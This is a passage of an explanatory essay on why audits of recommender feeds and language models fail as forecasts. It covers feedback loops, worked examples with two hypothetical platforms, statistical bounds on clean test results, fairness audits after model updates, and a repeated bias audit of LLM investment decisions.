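Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on feelings towards the other party. A language model scored political posts for eight traits, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and the extension acted on posts with at least four of them. People who saw 91% fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. People who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero, but the effects were in opposite directions, as expected, so each result supports the other.

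Results like these should carry over better than a comparison with a company's current ranking. The researchers know exactly what they changed, so they can describe the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts without knowing X's settings. The size of the effect still depends on how many such posts there are. They made up about a tenth of participants' feeds in the months before an election, and the study excluded people who saw little politics. If X had introduced its own emergency measures against hostile posts, the extension would have had fewer to remove.

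Stray and colleagues tested whether a similar approach works over a longer period and on several services. One of their rankings promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. The team calls this similar to Piccardi's result, but the gap narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own party, so their warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

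An effect this small need not contradict the 2020 study, because failing to find a significant effect does not show that there is none. The estimate also rests on fewer people than the 9,386 who took part, because the final survey received only 3,739 responses, although the team found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

The clearest reason not to generalise is that the same set of changes, tested on the same volunteers over the same months, had opposite effects on time spent on different services. The new rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased daily use of X by 0.32 minutes.

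The control group's feed on X may also have changed during the experiment, as Facebook's did in 2020, because the overhaul of X's recommender that Musk announced in December 2024 came about halfway through. Stray and colleagues should be able to check, because their extension recorded all 196 million items that participants saw in their algorithmic feeds. Such a record lets researchers detect changes to a control feed even if the company doesn't disclose them.

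### Results from 2020 that appeared in 2026

Browser extensions can't change feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. The company that runs an app can, but Meta has shown little interest in another such project. Jackson notes that Meta had no research partnership for the 2024 election. David Lazer, who worked on the 2020 project, wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* that Meta had not invited further independent research into the effects of its later changes to moderation.

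Papers from the 2020 project are still being published, so their dates can make the data seem newer than it is. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports a 2020 experiment that cut exposure by about 70% to sources that repeatedly published misinformation. The cut had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of such content.

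Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that this control group also had the emergency measures. The experiment therefore tested extra cleaning of a feed that Meta was already cleaning. The extra cleaning removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical participant saw on Facebook each day, so a small effect would have been hard to find.

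Nobody can now repeat the experiment in its original form in the US, even with Meta's help, because it used the verdicts of Meta's outside fact-checkers to identify untrustworthy sources, and Meta ended that programme in the US in April 2025. The researchers expect that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably" as a result. Their finding that most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources therefore describes Facebook in 2020, when fact-checkers still labelled posts and Meta used those labels to decide what to show.

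## Why a sound test can fail as a forecast

Meta deliberately changed Facebook's feed in 2020, with its emergency measures, and again in 2025, when it ended fact-checking in the US. But a feed can also change a great deal without any change to the software, because its users change. An audit that was accurate on the day of the test can therefore be a very poor forecast, even if the auditor made no mistakes and the company hid nothing.

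### Two platforms with the same audit result

Imagine a feed with only two kinds of video, harmless and harmful. Users watch an average of 60% of each harmless video and 20% of each harmful one. Call these watch rates *a* and *b*. The recommender uses them to set the probability that the next video is harmful:

*p* = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) = 0.2 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 25%

Suppose an auditor receives a perfect frozen copy of this system, without the kind of differences that exist between Meta's simulation and the real Facebook. About 25% of the videos it recommends are harmful. That share will stay the same whether the auditor runs the copy a thousand times or tests it again in a year, because *a* and *b* never change in the copy.

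On the live service, users respond to what they see. Suppose that seeing harmful videos makes people more interested in them, so that

next week's *b* = 0.2 + 0.8 × this week's *p*

In the second week, *b* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so *p* is 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 40%. The higher share then raises *b* again. We will call this platform Loop. Another platform, Level, has the same software and starts with the same watch rates, but its users' interest in harmful videos never changes.

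| | Loop: watch rate *b* | Loop: harmful share | Level: watch rate *b* | Level: harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (audit) | 0.20 | 25% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Week 2 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Week 3 | 0.52 | 46% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Week 4 | 0.57 | 49% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Long run | 0.60 | 50% | 0.20 | 25% |

Loop's harmful share doubles with no change in its code. It stops rising at 50% because a 50% share one week leads to a 50% share the next. If *p* is the harmful share, setting next week's share equal to this week's gives *p* = (0.2 + 0.8*p*) ÷ (0.8 + 0.8*p*), which simplifies to *p*² = 0.25, so *p* = 0.5.

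*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the study of such resting points to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a public prediction can come true even though it changes the outcome. It can, as long as the outcome responds to the prediction without sudden jumps. Herbert Simon's argument for this also applies to Loop. On a graph of next week's harmful share against this week's, Loop's curve rises from 25% when this week's share is 0% to 62.5% when it is 100%, so it has to cross the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. It crosses at 50%, so a forecast of 50% would hold once the feed got there. A forecast of 25% fails because a feed with 25% harmful videos this week will have 40% next week.

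An auditor cannot distinguish Loop from Level by testing the two frozen copies, because they contain the same code and data and so respond identically to every input. White-box access would not help either, since the auditor would find the same formula in both. Casper and colleagues are right that wider access helps to explain what a system does, but distinguishing Loop from Level requires a fact about people.

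In this example, one more week of live data would be enough to tell Loop from Level, because *b* would be 0.4 on Loop and still 0.2 on Level. After another week, the auditor could also estimate the strength of the effect. When Loop's share was 25%, the next week's watch rate was 0.40, and when the share was 40%, it was 0.52, so the effect is 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 0.8. On a real service, news and school holidays would also change *b*, so better evidence would come from an experiment in which the company showed randomly chosen users fewer harmful videos and compared their later watch rates with everyone else's.

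### Feeding new watch rates into the copy

The frozen copy is still useful if the company lets the auditor change *a* and *b*. The auditor can then work out the harmful share for conditions that have not occurred yet:

| Harmful watch rate *b* | Share when *a* = 0.6 | Share when *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% |

Each entry is a conditional prediction that holds for both platforms. The right-hand column also shows that the harmful share rises if people get bored with the harmless videos, even if the harmful ones become no more popular.

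A regulator could act on this table without forecasting anything. Suppose it wants no more than a third of the feed to be harmful. The feed reaches that limit when *b* is half of *a*, so the regulator could have the company report both watch rates every week and step in when *b* approaches 0.3. On Loop, that would happen in the second week.

The auditor can also combine the copy with a range of assumptions about users. If *b* = 0.2 + *kp*, where *k* is the strength of the effect, the long-run harmful share is 25% with *k* = 0, 30% with *k* = 0.2, 37% with *k* = 0.4 and 50% with *k* = 0.8. An auditor who thinks *k* lies between 0.2 and 0.4 can forecast a share of 30% to 37%. The forecast is only as reliable as the evidence for *k*. Ungruh and colleagues found that assumptions about users can affect a simulation more than the choice of recommender does.

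Real recommenders learn from millions of records instead of two averages, so the auditor would have to edit those records or ask the company to do so. The company might also retrain its model on the new data, which would change the formula. A copy that never retrains would then be wrong for every row but the first.

### Feedback loops and other shifts in the data

Researchers call predictions like Loop's performative because they help bring about what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. When Loop predicts that Marta will like a bicycle-repair video, it shows her the video, and she couldn't like it without seeing it.

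Creators respond to the recommender too. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats users, creators and the recommender as one system with several feedback loops that amplify biases. If harmful videos started to get more views on Loop, people would probably make more of them. The formula for *p* leaves out this response, and so would any frozen copy.

A feedback loop is one cause of distribution shift, a change in a system's inputs from those it was trained or tested on. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) calls the result "self-induced concept drift", because exposure to certain items reinforces the interests that the system then learns from. Other shifts come from outside, as when a war or an election changes what people post.

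In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) distinguish distribution shift, which is a change in the data alone, from stability, which is how little a model's performance changes when the data shift. Suppose a news story raises *b* from 0.20 to 0.45 on Level for a week. That rise is the shift, and the increase in the harmful share from 25% to 43% is the system's response. A recommender that ignored watch rates would not respond to the same shift. Level's harmful share returns to 25% when people lose interest in the story, but Loop's stays high because the feed keeps them interested.

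Some loops never settle. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave a simulated user a level of interest *μ* in each item, with

chance of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*μ*))

A click moves *μ*, the user's interest in an item, by a small step whose size depends on the item, and ignoring the item moves *μ* by the same amount in the opposite direction. Under mild conditions, *μ* provably ends up arbitrarily far from its starting point if the system keeps showing the item.

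They then ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing the user five items at a time. Four soon showed only the five items that reinforced interest most. The fifth chose items at random, and interest still drifted, but slowly. A recommender that knew the user's exact interests caused faster drift than two that had to learn them from clicks. A high accuracy score on audit day therefore doesn't show that a feed will stay the same, and in this model it suggests faster change.

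Jiang and colleagues suggest steadily adding new items and limiting how often a user sees each one. X's 48-hour limit on posts already ensures a steady supply of new posts, but an "item" in their model can also be a category, and a topic such as immigration doesn't expire.

Their theorems assume that clicking on something changes a person's interest in it. There is little evidence of how strongly this happens to real people. The counterfactual bots on YouTube can't provide any, because the interests of a bot that follows a fixed rule don't change. The experiments on an imitation of YouTube used people and found little effect on political beliefs, but the exposure was short.

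Measuring at a single date can even give the wrong direction of change. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated online shoppers and reported that the feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised that conclusion.

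The new simulation used the histories of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. Each simulated person took an item from the recommender's list with a set probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommender retrained at regular intervals. At the end of the runs, people with higher adoption rates had more varied histories. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate constant and followed people over time, variety fell with every recommender and in both data sets.

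An auditor who compared heavy and light users of recommendations on a single day would conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes, and would miss that everyone's tastes were narrowing over time. Some of this narrowing may come from how the simulated people were designed. When they chose independently, 40% of their options came from their own most frequent past choices. The rate at which they adopted recommendations mainly affected how varied their histories were, not whether variety fell.

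### What a thousand clean results prove

Some audits find no failures. Suppose a fraction *q* of accounts would receive a harmful video. The chance that none of *n* independent test accounts would receive one is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *n* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. After 1,000 clean results, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that *q* is below about 0.3%. In general, the limit is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

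This is a strong result for a simple test, but 0.3% of 10 million users is still 30,000 people. The bound also covers only accounts drawn the same way as the test accounts. A test with a thousand accounts posing as adults who like cooking doesn't measure what the system recommends to 13-year-olds who watch diet videos.

A random sample of all users' accounts can still miss rare histories that lead to harm. If one user in 1,000 has a history that always leads to harmful videos, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including no such user. An auditor who suspects a particular history should test it separately. For example, 300 clean results from accounts with that history would suggest that its failure rate is at most about 1%.

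The trials also have to be independent. Ten accounts that each watch 100 videos produce 1,000 results, but if harmful videos cluster in certain accounts, *n* is closer to 10. The exact limit for ten clean trials is 26%, which is too high to give much reassurance.

The bound can fail if users' behaviour changes after the test, just as it can if the sample is badly chosen. Suppose 2% of users take up a new craze next month that was not in the test. If the feed failed all of them, the overall failure rate could reach 2.3% without contradicting the earlier result of less than 0.3%. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that proving a system never misbehaves would mean testing every possible input.

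### Audits that hold after the model changes

Companies can change the model as well as the data, and several teams have worked out what an auditor can still guarantee after a model is replaced. They mostly study models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the gap between two groups' rates of "yes". In a feed, the decision might be whether to show an account a diet video on its first page, and the groups might be minors and adults.

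*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines when an audit result still holds after the model changes, if the new model gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked. An ordinary random sample does not guarantee that the result will hold. Suppose there are 2,000 possible viewing histories for minors, and the auditor tests 1,000 of them at random. A diet video appears in 100 cases, so the auditor correctly estimates a rate of about 10%. The company then retrains its model, which gives the same 1,000 answers as before. If the model is flexible enough, it could give any answers for the other 1,000 histories, so the true rate could now be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

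Yan and Zhang had in mind companies that deliberately change a model after an audit, but the same math applies to routine retraining. The audit's estimate was accurate, and the answers it tested still hold, but those answers don't limit how the retrained model responds to inputs the audit didn't test.

An auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can do better. Suppose the auditor knows that the system recommends diet videos to any account that has watched at least *c* of them, where *c* is a whole number from 1 to 100. The auditor can find *c* in at most seven tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Any later model of the same kind that gives the same results on those tests must have the same *c*, so the audit result still holds.

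Yan and Zhang's general method works in the same way. The auditor keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far and chooses the next question to narrow the range of possible gaps as much as possible in the worst case. When the range is small enough, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method needs fewer questions in the worst case, but finding the best question takes too much computation to be practical. They also designed a faster randomised method with a similar guarantee.

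This advantage disappears with very flexible models. Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model could give any combination of answers, no choice of questions beats a random sample. The tested answers then reveal nothing about the others, and

range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested)

The gap can run from −1 to +1, a range of 2. Testing 10% of each group narrows that range only to 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.2 would require testing 90% of each group.

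Godinot and colleagues then tried 500 configurations of four kinds of model on three standard data sets, with an audit sample of 10%. On the two larger data sets, simple linear models left little room for change. Some tree-based models, which can memorise their training data, came close to the maximum range of 2 on two of the three data sets. The team hopes these results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

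That conclusion is reasonable for an auditor who needs a guarantee, but the theorem is about the worst model that would give the same answers. A company's updated model will usually be much closer to the old one than that worst case is. The theorem therefore limits what an auditor can promise, but it is little help in estimating how much a typical update changes the model.

The assumption that tested answers stay the same is doubtful for feeds. An auditor can check it on a frozen copy by repeating the old questions. But the live service's answers would change as new videos arrive even if the model stayed the same, so a difference would not show that the company had replaced its model.

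Ajarra and Basu argue that requiring a model to keep the same answers it gave in the audit is also too restrictive, because it can leave the company almost no room to improve the model. They ask instead which new models would keep the audited property, even if individual answers change. For example, if the property is the overall rate at which teenagers are recommended diet videos, a new model could recommend them to different teenagers at the same rate and still pass.

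In their scheme, the company tells the auditor what kind of model it plans to switch to. In a weak audit, the auditor finds one model of that kind with the same gap between groups as the old one. In a strong audit, the auditor finds all of them, and Ajarra and Basu call this set the "prospect class". With *μ* for the gap and *ε* for the tolerated difference, a new model *f* belongs to it if

|*μ*(*f*) − *μ*(old model)| ≤ *ε*

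Auditing the gap can be easier than learning the whole model, because many sets of answers produce the same gap. For example, with two women and one man, there are eight possible sets of yes-or-no answers but only five gaps. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible when the company has a finite list of candidate models. Neither is possible when the new kind of model can fit an unlimited number of cases in every possible way.

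They tested the scheme on two small data sets by replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest, a more flexible model built from many decision trees. With 1,000 samples, their estimates of the gap were off by 0.023 on one data set and 0.008 on the other. Recommenders are far larger, and companies would have to declare their updates in advance, but a regulator could apply the basic idea by asking a company to show that a planned update keeps the share of harmful videos below a limit. The update wouldn't have to recommend the same videos as before.

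None of these guarantees would have helped with Loop. Its model returned the same output for the same *a* and *b* every week, so it passed every consistency test while the harmful share doubled.

### Scores that resist manipulation

Regulators increasingly accept a single figure, such as the average harm score of recommended videos, as evidence of compliance. But this average can fall even when people see as much harmful material as before. The software that assigns the scores may rate two versions of the same harmful video differently, so the average can fall simply because the lower-rated version becomes more common. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this.

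The auditor first publishes rules for deciding which versions are equivalent and groups them accordingly. Every version then gets the highest score of any version in its group, so swapping one for another no longer affects the result. This also gives an upper limit on real harm:

harmful share ≤ (measured score ÷ *α*) + *η*

To find *α*, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. The term *η* allows for errors in the grouping and labelling.

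In Burnat and Davidson's invented example, *α* is 0.85 and the labels are perfect, so if the measured score is 0.20, at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 23.5% of the feed is harmful. With the ordinary scores, a feed of only harmful videos could score as low as 0.10.

The limit is useless if the software misses a whole type of harm. If every version in one harmful group scores 0.05 or less, a measured score of 0.20 gives a limit of 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately. They also warn against using an average error rate for *η*, because a feed could consist mostly of videos the auditor mislabelled.

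The guarantee holds for any mix of listed videos a company recommends, which is an advantage over ordinary scores. It doesn't cover new versions outside the published rules, and Burnat and Davidson tested it only on synthetic data. It also applies only to the feed the auditor measured. On Loop, the repaired score would rise along with the harmful share, so it is useful for weekly monitoring but not as a forecast.

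### Editing a user's history

The experiment with *a* and *b* changed two averages for the whole platform. An auditor can do something similar for one person by asking what the system would have shown that person if they had behaved differently. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues) proposed such measures to separate the algorithm's effects from those of users' own preferences. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed how to calculate some of them.

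One example is a user whose feed is full of cat videos. If lower ratings for past cat videos would have led to a more varied feed, the narrowness is partly the user's own doing. If the user now starts watching dog videos and still gets only cat videos, the user has little control over the feed.

Sharma and colleagues define two measures. *Reachability* is how high a user could raise the probability of being recommended a given item by changing their own ratings. *Instability* is how much another user could change the first user's recommendations by changing their own ratings. Each measure has a past and a future version. The past version keeps the items that the user actually saw, edits the ratings and recalculates today's recommendations. The future version lets each new rating affect what the user sees next, so it includes part of the feedback loop.

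An auditor with black-box access can estimate these measures by trial. The auditor nudges the ratings slightly in opposite directions, compares the resulting recommendations, moves the ratings in whichever direction has the greater effect, and repeats. Sharma and colleagues tried this on two recommenders trained on about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The black-box method gave the same answer for instability as a method with access to the model's internals, but it found smaller gains in reachability, so an outside auditor would tend to underestimate how much control users have.

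Editing five ratings instead of one gave users more control over their own recommendations, but it also gave other users more influence over those recommendations. For most pairs of users, one could change the other's recommendations either almost completely or hardly at all, at least with the simpler of the two recommenders.

The measures describe the largest change possible under the best choice of ratings, and few real users would choose ratings close to those. They also require a system that the auditor can rerun with an altered past. Kaplan and colleagues' cloned TikTok accounts approximate this on a live service, but a company could do it much more easily by editing real histories in a test environment. Even that test would show the auditor only how the feed responds to people, whereas Loop and Level differed in how people respond to the feed.

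### The same bias audit a year later

The repeated TikTok audit could not separate a change in the system from changes in the content and the audit method. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had an easier task, because researchers can give a language model exactly the same input a year later. The study asked models to act as investors, read a start-up's pitch and decide how much money to give it. The founders differed only in name, which signalled gender and origin, and in university, which was either elite, such as Harvard or Oxford, or less prestigious, such as Utah or Sussex.

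Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. Each run used 216 founder profiles, 25 times each. The table shows the advantage of an elite education in standard deviations of the amount invested:

| Model in September 2025 | Advantage | What happened to the model | Advantage in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.47 | Still available under the same name | 0.37 |
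| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.42 | Retired | 0.41 (successor) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.24 | Withdrawn from the service used for the audit | 0.77 (successor) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.23 | Retired | 0.51 (successor) |

GPT-4.1 is the only model whose results can be compared directly. Although the prompts were byte-for-byte identical, the advantage it gave elite graduates fell from roughly €17,000 to €13,000. The advantage it gave founders with French names, which was 0.30 in 2025, disappeared.

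A joint test of nine such effects found a significant change (*p* = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest test, which accounts for the small number of names and the number of comparisons. GPT-4.1's pattern of bias therefore fairly clearly changed, but it is much less clear which parts of it did. A repeat after five weeks gave 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026, so the drop over the year was probably not just variation between runs. The cause is unknown, partly because the 2025 responses were saved without a record of exactly which model had produced them.

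A result can mislead when it carries over to a new model. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, though, the gap between the amounts elite founders and others received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

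Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period during which an audit result still describes what a given model name returns. This period can end through "version drift", when the provider changes how it runs the same model, or "product drift", when the provider replaces or retires the model behind the name. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

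Users of these models can't count on much warning. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from nothing to six months, and no provider contractually guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice for models like the ones in the study but gave three. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

Some of the 2025 findings outlasted the models tested. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months. Facchini explains this with a theory of "evidence anchoring". A bias that many models share can persist after any one of them is replaced, while a measurement of it applies only to the model and date tested. The theory fits the data, though Facchini developed it after seeing the first two rounds. It suggests that "language models favour elite graduates" was a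 much safer forecast than "GPT-4.1 favours them by 0.47".

Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models, recording which version produced each response and repeating an audit whenever the provider changes the model. Recommender audits could benefit from all three, since feeds don't normally come with a version number. But repeating audits only when the model changes would have meant never repeating one on Loop, because the version number would have been the same every week.
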